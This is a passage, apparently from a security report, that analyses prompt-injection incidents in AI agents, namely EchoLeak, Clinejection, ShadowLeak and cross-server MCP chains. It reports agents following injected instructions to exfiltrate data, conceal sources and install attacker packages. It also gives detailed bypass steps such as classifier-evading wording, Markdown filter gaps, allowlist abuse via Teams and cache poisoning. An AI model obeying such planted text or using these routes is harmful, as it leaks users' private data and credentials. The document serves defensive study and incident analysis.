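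The rate of 19 in 20 is also uncertain. A true rate of about 75% could produce it by chance, and the sample contained no chain reports from servers with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31% of the chain reports in the full collection.

SCAN-MCP's largest omission, a deliberate one, is any chain that crosses from one server to another. Its graph contains the tools of only one server, but users routinely connect several servers to the same agent.

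### Chains across separate servers

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied attacks that combine non-malicious servers. The attacker only has to publish text that the victim's agent will read. In their example, a user asks for recent posts about a conference, and one post contains instructions for the agent to read a settings file containing passwords and email it to an address for a "security audit". The attack needs a tool that brings in outside text, one that reads private data and one that sends data out. These tools can come from three developers working independently.

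To find out how common such tools are, the researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools and built a system called MCP-SEC. A language model read each tool's description and noted which of the three abilities it seemed to have. Three people reviewed the results, which left 5,666 candidates. MCP-SEC then asked an agent in the code editor Cursor to use each candidate. It planted marked text and fake secrets where it could, and the reviewers checked the logs.

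This confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers. Of these, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. The real numbers may be higher, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily get. These tools are working as intended, since an email tool, for example, is supposed to send email.

Only two of the 370 servers had all three abilities, so a reviewer who examined servers one at a time would have found almost no complete chains. Yet there are more than 37 million ways to pick one tool of each kind from the confirmed set. The researchers tested ten of these combinations, mostly random combinations of popular tools from different servers. They ran each one ten times in Cursor with approval requests switched off.

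Nine of the ten chains sent private data to the attacker at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded overall. Among those nine, success ranged from one run in ten to eight in ten, with the highest rate for a chain of web fetching, file reading and Gmail. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a record collection. Zhao and colleagues think these tools were too unrelated for the model to use them together naturally.

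The researchers then tested the web, file and Gmail chain with seven model settings, five applications and three styles of malicious text. Results depended mostly on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 runs and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each. Those models are now more than a year old, so these rates don't apply to current products. The zero-leak results are also limited because the researchers used only three fixed texts, and a real attacker could keep rewriting them.

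Approval requests would have interrupted some of these attacks. But Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced users let the agent act without asking.

### The Git server and its neighbour

A flaw in one server can also become more serious when another is present. Anthropic maintains an official MCP server for Git, a program that records the history of a software project. In January 2026, the security company Cyata described three flaws in this server in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*.

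Users could tell the server which project to work on, but it never checked whether a request was for that project. It could also create a new Git project in any folder, and one of its tools passed text from the request to Git in a way that let an attacker overwrite files. An attacker whose text reached the model could use these flaws to destroy files or bring private ones into the conversation, but none of them let the attacker run a program.

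To run a command, the attacker needed the model to have a tool for writing files. Many users already had one, either from Anthropic's Filesystem server or built into their code editor. Git's settings can name a command to run whenever somebody adds a file to a project. The attacker's text could lead the model to create a project with the Git server, write such a setting with the Filesystem server, and then add a file with the Git server, which would make Git run the attacker's command.

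Cyata's researchers first considered using *hooks*, scripts that Git runs at certain moments, but a hook needs permission to run as a program, and neither kind of file-writing tool gave it that permission. They then searched Git's other features until they found one that didn't need the permission. MCP-SEC would be unlikely to discover such a chain from the tools' descriptions, and SCAN-MCP's graph would not contain the chain because it crosses two servers.

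Cyata first reported the missing checks on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic marked the report as "informative" the next day. Cyata sent a second report in July that included the overwriting flaw and the way to run commands. Anthropic reopened the case that month, accepted the report in September and committed a fix on 17 December. Unlike machines A and B, the Git server had ordinary bugs that a test of the server alone could reveal, but such a test would have shown only part of what an attacker could do with them.

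### What each search method misses

A tester has three main ways to search before release. *Static search* examines code or descriptions without running the system, as most of SCAN-MCP does. It can cover thousands of tools with few resources, including sequences that nobody has thought of. It misses tools whose code it can't find or that depend on outside services, and it can't establish whether a model would make the calls. It also depends on what the tester counts as part of the system. In the help-desk example, a graph of tools would omit the nightly refund job because the model can't call it as a tool.

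In *model checking*, a program checks every state that a simplified description of the system can reach, in every order of events. Automated checking of this general kind produced the counterexamples in the formal models of agent protocols. It covers the description thoroughly, but the actual product may differ from the description. Brackin and colleagues acknowledged that Romulus, a 1990s set of tools for proving that designs keep secrets, had no way to connect a design to its code.

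Code that follows the description can still leak. McLean explains that an implementation may correctly omit behaviour that the description allows, and that secrecy may have depended on that behaviour. Suppose a programmer builds machine A so that it never exchanges outside messages. The description allows this, but the odd-or-even answer now applies only to the cleared user's messages.

The tester also has to choose the right property to check. If the number of outside messages were even 99% of the time, machine A would still be deducibility secure because an uncleared user could rule nothing out, but that user could be right 99% of the time by guessing "even". For an agent, the tester must also describe what the language model might do. The cautious choice is to assume it can make any call at any time, but the checker will then report many chains that no real model would follow.

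*Live testing* runs the actual product with its actual model. A successful attack settles the matter for that combination, but a failed one settles little. If a chain works with probability $p$ in each independent run, the probability that $k$ runs all fail is

$$(1-p)^k.$$

A chain that works one time in ten will fail in all ten of a tester's runs 35% of the time, and the tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The chain with the record collection, which failed ten times, could still succeed about 25% of the time. These figures apply to one malicious text and one model, and the tester has to start again when either changes.

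The methods work best in sequence, with a static search to find suspicious chains and live tests to try them. Unlike researchers who survey a whole marketplace, a team releasing one product knows which servers its agent will use. The team can therefore put all of those servers' tools in one graph, add stores and scheduled jobs by hand, and test far more of the resulting chains.

The team can also reuse its work. Adding a tool to a set of $n$ creates $2n$ new ordered pairs, so a tenth tool adds 18 to the existing 72. The team has to examine only those 18, then rerun the ordinary code that traces paths through the whole graph, since one new link can complete a chain whose other links already existed. When a vendor updates one of the ten tools, the team has to recheck the 18 pairs that include it.

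## The EchoLeak and Clinejection incidents, step by step

Two companies learned from outsiders, after release, that their products contained an unsafe combination of components. EchoLeak, made public in June 2025, let a stranger extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, by sending an email. From December 2025 to February 2026, Clinejection let anyone with a GitHub account steal the credentials that the makers of Cline, an AI coding tool, use to publish their software. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and Microsoft reports no victims, but somebody used a stolen Cline credential to send users an unauthorised release.

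### EchoLeak: getting instructions in

Copilot answers an employee's questions using the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can query it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security reached it from outside with a single email. Microsoft was responsible for every component described below except the browser and the underlying OpenAI model. Ravia knew of no setting customers could have used to prevent the attack.

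The mailbox accepted the email because companies need to hear from strangers. Microsoft then relied on a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to keep prompt injections away from Copilot's model. The classifier worked only if an attack looked different from ordinary mail. It was reasonable to expect that of crude attacks, which address the assistant and tell it to ignore its instructions. The researchers wrote their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia partly blames a shortage of realistic attacks for training such classifiers. More training might have stopped this email, but an attacker could have tried another wording.

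Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email during a conversation. When an employee asks a question, Copilot's search component picks passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Such components commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers, like a position on a map, and choose the passages nearest to the question. A short email has one position and matches few questions, so the researchers sent a long one with sections on staff matters such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each section.

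They had also considered a subtler method, changing some random characters in a text. They expected that a language model would still understand the altered text, but that its position on the map could move a long way. Using an OpenAI model that calculates such positions, they found that a text and its altered copy could score as low as 0.7 for similarity, where identical texts score 1. The unrelated phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science" scored higher. An attacker could thus spread copies of one message across the map. The researchers couldn't tailor this method to Copilot because Microsoft had not published which search model it used.

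People called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. But the employee did have to use Copilot. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack started when the employee asked Copilot about a topic the email covered.

The search component allowed anything the employee could read into the same answer. Its permission check was correct, since the employee could open both the stranger's email and the company's files. But it checked only who could read a text, and the model also needed information about who had written it. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based on published accounts, Reddy and Gujral (2025) propose that Copilot should answer from internal sources by default and add outside mail only when the user asks for it. This would have stopped the attack at this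 step for a question about parental leave, but it would have helped less if the employee had asked Copilot to compare a supplier's email with an internal budget.

The model then followed the email's instructions and wrote the most sensitive information in its context into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs a model to data from inside it. The model acted as a confused deputy. Anything in the context could leak, including earlier messages in the chat and any files Copilot had retrieved for the question. Labelling the email as untrusted would not have reliably prevented the leak.

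### EchoLeak: getting data out

Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings, links and images. A link can carry stolen data in its address, and the attacker's server receives that data when somebody clicks. Microsoft had anticipated this and used a filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers.

The filter recognised the common form of a Markdown link, in which the address directly follows the link's text. It missed a second form, which puts the address elsewhere in the document, but the chat page still displayed that form as a working link. The filter and the page thus interpreted the same answer differently, as command filters and Bash do. Microsoft could have avoided the mismatch by letting the page interpret the Markdown first and then removing outside addresses from the result.

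At this point the attack still needed the user to click a link. The researchers removed that step by having the model write an image instead, since Markdown uses nearly the same notation for both and the filter had the same gap for images. The data then left without a click, as in the SpAIware attack, because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays a page. Browsers do this on almost every website, so it is hard to fault the chat page for relying on it. If Copilot's answers had not displayed images, the attack would still have needed a click.

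Microsoft had one more defence. Its chat page gave the browser a *content security policy*, which here was a list of the addresses the browser could load images from. The researchers' server wasn't on the list, so the browser blocked requests to it. But the list had dozens of entries, and some covered every address under Teams or under SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites.

The policy allowed these addresses because they belonged to Microsoft. This kept data from strangers only if no service at those addresses would forward a request elsewhere. The researchers first found a SharePoint feature that did so, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams service that fetched any address given in a request and required no invitation. Reddy and Gujral describe it as a service for generating previews, which has to fetch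 outside pages to work. The browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams requested a page from the attacker's server at an address that contained the stolen data.

Either side could have blocked this step. Copilot's developers could have listed only the exact addresses that Copilot's images come from. The Teams service could have required a signature showing that a Microsoft program created the request, as Reddy and Gujral suggest.

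Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. The attack could steal data without this instruction, but with it, the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and an investigator would have had no obvious reason to look at the email.

### Microsoft's repair

Aim Security spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned and reported the chain to Microsoft in January 2025. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives Aim's account of what followed. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found more security issues around the flaw in May. The repair took five months, which Aim's Adir Gruss called very long for such a flaw. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right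 teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral date this fix to May. Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Microsoft classified it as critical, and Aim reported a severity of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

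Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and its advisory states that nobody had exploited the flaw. Aim was not aware of any victims either. Outsiders can't check this because Microsoft holds the records of what Copilot retrieved and what Teams fetched.

Reddy and Gujral list eight defences and mark which steps of the attack each would have stopped. They ran no experiments, so these are predictions, and some are doubtful. For example, they predict that using only internal sources by default would not have stopped the zero-click leak. Elsewhere, they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails for questions about internal projects. The second statement is more convincing, since a model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives. They also expect a list of allowed addresses to stop the leak, but Copilot already had such a list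 for images, and it failed because Teams was on it.

### Clinejection: from a bug report to publishing credentials

Cline's developers work in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can open an *issue*, a post that reports a bug or requests a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated job that used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse and answer each new issue. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026), by the researcher who found the flaw, largely agree on how an attacker could go from opening an issue to obtaining Cline's publishing credentials.

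Cline's job inserted the issue's title into Claude's instructions. Cline had allowed any GitHub user to start the job and had given Claude a shell. This setup probably seemed safe because a job that answers strangers has to accept their posts, and this one could only read the repository and write to issues. The only secret it could reach directly was the API key for Claude. Khan recommended letting Claude read files and use a few GitHub commands, but not run a shell or change files, which would have stopped the attack at its first step.

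Because Claude had access to the shell, an issue title could lead it to install a software package. The package's address began with the name of Cline's own repository but could lead to code in an attacker's copy. Installers run a package's set-up script automatically, so Claude had no opportunity to inspect it first. In Khan's tests, Claude installed the package every time.

The attacker could now run programs inside the job, but the job had no credentials for publishing Cline. The attacker could reach those credentials through the build cache, as in the later TanStack attack. GitHub let any job on a project's main branch read and write that branch's cache, even if the job's definition never mentioned caching. Cline's nightly release job, which publishes an experimental version at about 2 a.m. UTC, used the same cache. Sharing a cache saves time, but GitHub's design treated every job on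 the main branch as equally trustworthy, including the triage job, which took commands from strangers. The danger was known in general, and GitHub describes this kind of cache poisoning in the documentation of CodeQL, its code scanner.

An attacker still had to replace existing entries in GitHub's cache, which nobody can overwrite and which the triage job had no permission to delete. However, GitHub gives each repository 10 GB of cache by default and removes old entries when the cache exceeds that limit. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save harmful ones under the same names.

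GitHub had recently made this much easier. It used to check the cache limit only once every 24 hours, so an attacker who flooded the cache might have waited a day for the genuine entries to disappear. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced hourly checks from November. On 20 November, GitHub (2025) also began selling extra cache space and told projects that nothing would change if they kept the default settings. Khan and Cline both write that GitHub now removes entries immediately, and Khan's method needs only one job and a few minutes. Even hourly checks would have left an attacker plenty of time before the next nightly release.

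GitHub warned in its notice that more frequent checks might evict useful cache entries, but it did not mention attacks. A team that had assessed its jobs in October, when displacing a cache entry could take a day, would have had no reason to reassess them in December. Cline added its triage job a month after the change. That same month, Khan updated Cacheract, his public tool for demonstrating cache attacks, to automate the whole sequence.

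As at TanStack, the nightly job looked up its cached packages by a hash of the package list, not of the packages themselves. According to a comment in the job's definition, it was meant to reuse packages only if the list matched exactly. The harmful entry did not need to contain packages, because Cacheract uses the restored files to replace the clean-up step of a standard GitHub component, which then runs the attacker's program at the end of the job. Cline's production release job did not use the cache, and production releases also needed a maintainer's approval. Downloading the packages afresh each time would have stopped the attack at the nightly job and added a few minutes to each run.

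The nightly job's credentials made those precautions useless. On the two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension, a publishing token covers all of a publisher's extensions. On npm, a token can cover a single package, but Cline published the nightly and production versions of its command-line program under the same package name. A token from the nightly job could therefore publish a production release without the production job or its approver. A separate publisher account and package name for nightly releases would have limited the nightly credentials to those releases, as developers could reasonably have assumed they already were.

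### The researcher's tests and the attacker's actions

Khan tested the first part of the chain in a copy of Cline's repository, using his own key for Claude, and showed that an issue title could make Claude run a program. He worked out the rest from Cline's public job definitions and from cache attacks he had carried out elsewhere. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) includes his later statement that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

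Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but nobody at Cline addressed the report.

Somebody else tried to exploit the flaw twelve days before Khan published anything about it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. An account called glthub-actions, which imitates GitHub's name with an "l" in place of the "i", had opened the issue on 28 January with a title written to make Claude install a package from the account's copy of Cline. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Khan's own attempts had been visible in his public test copy since 2 January, and Bargury concludes that the attacker copied the method from there.

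The evidence for the next steps is less direct. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way characteristic of Cacheract. Khan took this as a sign that somebody had poisoned the cache, perhaps with his own tool, but could not tell whether they had entered through the triage job. On 10 February he received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials for npm and for one of the two extension marketplaces.

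Bargury is highly confident that glthub-actions stole the credentials and published the unauthorised release, but he presents no record connecting the account to the release. He also says the theft happened in the same minute that the account opened the issue, whereas in Khan's chain the attacker would have had to wait for a nightly job to run. The connection is still plausible, because the account's method and timing fit the attack.

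The attacker's motive is also uncertain. The day before, the account had probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for security researchers. The later release installed a legitimate program instead of malware. Bargury infers from this that the attacker was probably a researcher making a demonstration. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker's identity and goal were unclear.

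### The token that Cline did not revoke

Khan published his findings on 9 February. Within half an hour, Cline removed the triage job and began replacing its credentials. It also stopped using the cache in jobs that publish releases.

For npm, however, Cline's staff deleted the wrong token, leaving the stolen one active. They checked their work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active ones. Cline had relied on that page to list every token that could publish its package, but it did not show the stolen one.

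Khan forwarded the anonymous email to Cline the day he received it. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens, and had compared every release since 21 December with its source code and found nothing unauthorised. The second claim was correct, but checking past releases couldn't show whether a stolen token still worked, whereas trying to use the old token would have.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that monitoring software from the security company StepSecurity flagged the release fourteen minutes later. A user account had published it, and it lacked signed provenance. According to Likhith, all earlier releases had come from GitHub's automated jobs with provenance attached, but Cline's own account suggests that provenance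 began with version 2.4.0.

If Likhith is right, Cline had already adopted the safer way of publishing but had not disabled the old one. In The Hacker News, Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs advised maintainers to turn off publishing with ordinary tokens once they have an alternative. A user's installer could also have rejected the release because its provenance was missing.

Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as unsafe seven minutes later. It then revoked the correct token. Cline now publishes to npm only through GitHub's automated jobs, which need no long-lived token. It also requires staff to check a credential itself after replacing it.

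### What happened to Cline's users

Anyone who installed version 2.3.0 of Cline during the roughly eight hours it was available also got OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent they hadn't asked for, according to Cline's advisory, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026). The attacker had changed only the file that describes the package, not Cline's program. The release did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors. The advisory rates the severity as low.

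Users downloaded version 2.3.0 about 4,000 times, and Microsoft's security staff noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install silently because it has broad access to a computer and can keep running in the background. Plate pointed out that this release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service, so the low rating is reasonable for the harm users actually suffered.

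Bargury objected that the severity could not have been higher. He has a point about the access the attacker gained, since the same token could have sent malware to the same 4,000 installations. The extension, which had 5 million installs according to Cline, was vulnerable to the same attack until Cline replaced its marketplace tokens on 9 February.

### Coding errors, reasonable designs and single cuts

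An attack may have several routes, and a repair that blocks one can leave another open. Let $R_1, \dots, R_m$ be the known routes, each written as the set of links that the attacker needs. A set of repaired links $C$ stops them all only if

$$C \cap R_k \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } k.$$

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) calls such a set of controls a *cut set*. Controlling a single link is enough if every route passes through it.

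Aim's researchers found three ways to get data out of Copilot: a link that the employee clicks, an image fetched through SharePoint and an image fetched through Teams. Removing Teams from the list of allowed addresses would have left the other two. But all three worked only because the link filter missed the second form of Markdown, so correcting the filter would have blocked them all. The table shows whether fixing each step in the two incidents would have blocked the attack.

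| Link | What was wrong | Would a repair there have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: injection classifier | A design with known limits | Only against similar wording |
| EchoLeak: search component | A reasonable design | Yes, if it kept outside mail apart from internal data |
| EchoLeak: link filter | A coding error | Yes, for the three known ways out |
| EchoLeak: automatic image loading | A reasonable design | No, because a clicked link still worked |
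| EchoLeak: Teams on the image list | Two reasonable designs that did not fit together | No, because SharePoint and clicked links remained |
| Clinejection: triage job with a shell | A configuration error | Yes |
| Clinejection: shared cache | A risky design by GitHub | Yes, for the publishing credentials |
| Clinejection: nightly job using the cache | A reasonable design | Yes, for the publishing credentials |
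| Clinejection: nightly tokens | The registries' rules and Cline's choice of names | Only for production releases |

The easiest repair in each case was also the narrowest. Correcting Copilot's link filter would have barely affected users, but the model would still have followed instructions in strangers' emails, and the attack would have worked again through any other route for sending data out. Microsoft's discovery of further problems in May suggests that this concern was real. Like the attacks across separate MCP servers, EchoLeak needed outside text, private data and a way to send that data out, a combination that Willison (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta". Copilot needs private data to be useful, and employees expect it to read their mail, so removing the third element would have disrupted users least.

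Cline could have stopped the attack at four points, and removing Claude's access to the shell would have been the most effective. A hostile title could still have produced a misleading reply to a bug report, but it could not have run a program. Stopping the cache from passing files to the nightly job would have protected the publishing credentials but left the Claude key exposed.

These cuts would have worked only before the theft. Khan's report gave Cline nearly four weeks before glthub-actions opened its issue, and removing the triage job in that time would have blocked the route Khan had described. By 9 February the attacker probably had the token, so closing the route no longer helped and Cline had to revoke the token. Grafana Labs had the same problem three months later, when intruders used the one credential its staff had missed.

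On 26 June 2026, four months after the Cline release and about six weeks after the TanStack attack, GitHub made one of the cuts for every project at once. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that if an outsider can trigger a job and it runs in the main branch's context, the job can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it. Cline's triage job met both conditions, as did the TanStack job that measured library sizes. A job that loses write access logs a warning and continues without saving to the cache, so some projects now need a separate, trusted job to fill it. That month GitHub also began letting projects restrict who can trigger their jobs, according to its overview of the changes (GitHub, 2026).

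## Finding the cause and who must repair it

The researchers who found EchoLeak and Clinejection had worked out the attacks themselves, so they could explain each step in order. A company that discovers a wrong payment or a leaked file starts with that result and whatever its systems recorded, and must work backwards to the cause. It may then find that several organisations contributed to the failure and that none of them considers the repair its job.

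### Why logs mislead

Security staff usually search a log for a suspicious entry, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. When text has misled an agent, every entry can look ordinary. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* describes a case from Snyk Labs in which an agent has one MCP server for fetching web pages and another for converting files. When a user asks for a summary of a page, hidden text on the page leads the agent to convert a private file and then send its contents out in a web request. The log shows a fetch, a conversion and another fetch, all of which the user might normally want, but it does not record that the text on the page led to the conversion.

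The same log entries can also have different causes. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor trained into a model, a false entry in its memory, a harmful plugin and an instruction in today's email can all produce the same tool call. To identify the cause, an investigator would need evidence that a log of tool calls doesn't contain: the model's weights for the backdoor, the memory store for the false entry, the installed files for the plugin and the mailbox for the email.

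Some of the evidence may be old. The poisoned cache at TanStack went unused for almost eight hours, and an instruction in an assistant's memory can stay inactive for months. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical case in which one person plants a rule in a shared memory record and someone else later sends the email that triggers it. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would find the email and probably end its investigation there.

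The model's own explanation is weak evidence too, because hostile text can also contain instructions about what the model should say. The EchoLeak email, for example, included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email.

### ShadowLeak: data that left from the provider's servers

Records also belong to different organisations, and the customer may hold none of the relevant ones. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources and writes reports. Users could connect it to Gmail. Radware's researchers sent a test mailbox an email containing instructions that a person would not notice. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read the instructions, took an employee's name and address from another message, and sent them to the researchers' server by opening a web address that contained them.

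In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so the company's network equipment could have recorded it. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request, so the company's web gateway and the monitoring software on its computers had nothing to record. Google's logs might have shown ChatGPT reading the mailbox, but the user had asked for that.

OpenAI's own records would not have been easy to search either. The agent refused to put plain personal data into a web address but agreed to encode it first, because the email presented the encoding, which anyone can reverse, as a security measure. Radware explains that the software making the request received what looked like a harmless string, so the model and the software below it interpreted the same data differently. Someone searching for the employee's name in the requests would also have missed it, because it was encoded.

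Radware also noticed that OpenAI's restrictions stopped the agent from opening the suspicious address only some of the time, so the researchers added an instruction to keep trying. They report that the final version succeeded in every test but don't say how many tests they ran. OpenAI has since discussed what appears to be the same email and reported that it worked about half the time with one particular user request. Both figures could be right, because the wording of the email, the user's request and the state of ChatGPT's defences may have differed. An investigator can therefore conclude very little from a single rerun.

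Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. The flaw was made public on 18 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. A customer would have had to ask OpenAI to find out whether anyone had used the attack in the meantime.

### The tracing procedure

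1. Copy the logs, memory, caches and retrieved documents before anyone cleans up.
2. Join the records by task.
3. Start at the harmful action and list everything that the component responsible had received. Do the same for each sender, and continue until you reach inputs from outside the system.
4. In an isolated copy whose tools cannot affect anything real, remove or replace one input and rerun the task many times.
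5. Restore that input, change another and compare how often the failure occurs.

The second step works well only if developers have given each task an identifier that every component logs and passes on. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call the resulting chain of records "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data to the effect of the action, with one entry for every handoff between agents. Without an identifier, an investigator has to match records by time, which becomes guesswork when an agent handles hundreds of tasks at once.

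The records must also include what the model read. If a log keeps only a hash of each document, investigators can confirm that a saved copy is the right one, but they can't rerun a task from the hash alone. But keeping the full text makes the log another store of private emails that somebody has to protect.

Suppose the invented kitchen shop discovers in June that its nightly job refunded £150 for a kettle that nobody had returned. The shop traces the payment from the bank's record to the job, then through the job's log to a summary, and from the summary to a ticket. It has saved the model's input for that ticket, which consisted of the developers' instructions, the ticket and three passages from the document index. One passage is a copy of a ticket from March, in which a customer had made up a policy of refunding broken kettles without a return. The June ticket says only that a kettle has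 broken. An investigator who stopped at the June ticket might accuse an honest customer of fraud.

To test the March passage, the shop should replace it with a harmless one of similar length. Deleting it would also make the model's input shorter and might lead the search component to fill the gap with something else. The shop also has to reset the memory and caches before every run. Otherwise one run can affect the next, and the calculation below no longer holds.

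### How many reruns are enough

As in live testing before release, $n$ independent runs all miss a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the share of runs in which it occurs. To see it at least once with probability $c$, an investigator needs

$$1-(1-p)^n \ge c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The inequality changes direction in the last step because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once when it occurs in 5% of runs, the formula gives 58.4, so the investigator needs 59 runs. For the same chance, the investigator needs five runs if the failure occurs in half of all runs, and 299 if it occurs in 1%.

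The same number of runs can be used to test a change. Suppose the false refund appears in 5% of the shop's reruns, and then in none of 59 runs without the March passage. If the passage made no difference, 59 clean runs would happen only about 5% of the time. The passage therefore probably matters, but removing it may not have eliminated the failure. With a remaining failure rate of 1%, 59 clean runs would still happen more than half the time.

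The 5% failure rate is itself an estimate. Five failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate below 2%, and 59 runs are far too few to test for a failure that rare. Testing many inputs can also produce false leads. Even if the rate is 5%, an investigator who tests ten irrelevant inputs with 59 runs each has a 39% chance of finding at least one whose removal appears to stop the failure. Repeating the test for every input that seems to matter helps rule these out. If removing an input only lowers the failure rate, say from 5% to 2%, detecting the difference reliably takes nearly 600 runs with the input and as many without it.

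Sometimes the investigator cannot reproduce the failure. The provider may have updated the model since the incident, or a web page that the agent read may have changed. The investigator then has a plausible explanation based on the records but has not confirmed it with a test.

### When several links are the cause

In the shop's case, replacing the June ticket with a question about delivery times would also stop the refund. So would disconnecting the nightly job. Let $A$ mean that the index contains the false policy, $B$ that a customer reports a broken kettle, and $C$ that the job pays whatever the summary contains. The wrong payment needs all of them:

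$$F = A \wedge B \wedge C.$$

Removing one input at a time and rerunning the system identifies every necessary link. Here there are three, and the reruns don't single out one as "the" cause. The shop may blame the customer who invented the policy, but it can't change that customer and still wants people to report broken kettles, so it would look for a repair at the index or the job. In the Snyk Labs case, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* likewise finds four controls that failed together: web text could steer later actions, one agent could use both servers, the user's consent did not separate the summary from the file, and the log did not connect the steps.

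Removing inputs one at a time can also miss a cause. The EchoLeak email repeated its instructions in every section. If any one copy is enough to cause the failure, then $F = A_1 \vee A_2 \vee \dots$, and the failure still occurs when a single section is removed, so no section appears to be a cause. An investigator who finds no necessary input should remove inputs in groups, for example everything from one sender.

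### Can a model find the faulty step?

Reruns take a lot of computation, so researchers have tried asking a language model to read the log instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. For the step, they chose the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which applies the removal test by judgement instead of by rerunning. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

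*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) improved on this by having the model infer why an agent acted as it did, propose a small correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the step that caused the failure in 47% of cases from automatically generated systems and 29% of cases from systems that people designed. Both studies used models from 2025, so current models may well do better.

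The tasks in Who&When failed because an agent made a mistake, for example in a search or a calculation, and nobody was trying to hide it. An attacker can write text that misleads both the model that acted and the model reading the log. An attacker can also spread the cause over several steps, whereas the study labels only one step per failure. A model's answer is useful for deciding which input to remove first, but the reruns are still needed to confirm that answer.

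### Security rules that no protocol enforces

Once the shop has found its three links, it can assign the repair itself because it runs both the index and the job. When an agent connects programs from several makers, no single party runs them all. A rule that text from the web must not lead the agent to read private files and send them out would have stopped the Snyk Labs attack. It is not clear who is responsible for that rule, because the maker of the web server controls fetching, the maker of the conversion server controls files, and the application lets the model choose between them.

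*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, published in June 2026, examined how often this happens. Its system, AgentThread, covers five protocols: MCP, the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) for delegating tasks, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) for identifying agents across networks, the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors. AgentThread works in stages:

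1. It extracts the rules from each protocol's documents and records whether a rule is mandatory, recommended, optional or missing. It also records who has to follow it.
2. It turns the rules into a formal model, with extra actions for an attacker.
3. A model checker looks for the shortest sequence of up to twelve operations that breaks a security requirement.
4. Where possible, AgentThread replays that sequence against the protocol's real software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code from which programmers build their products.

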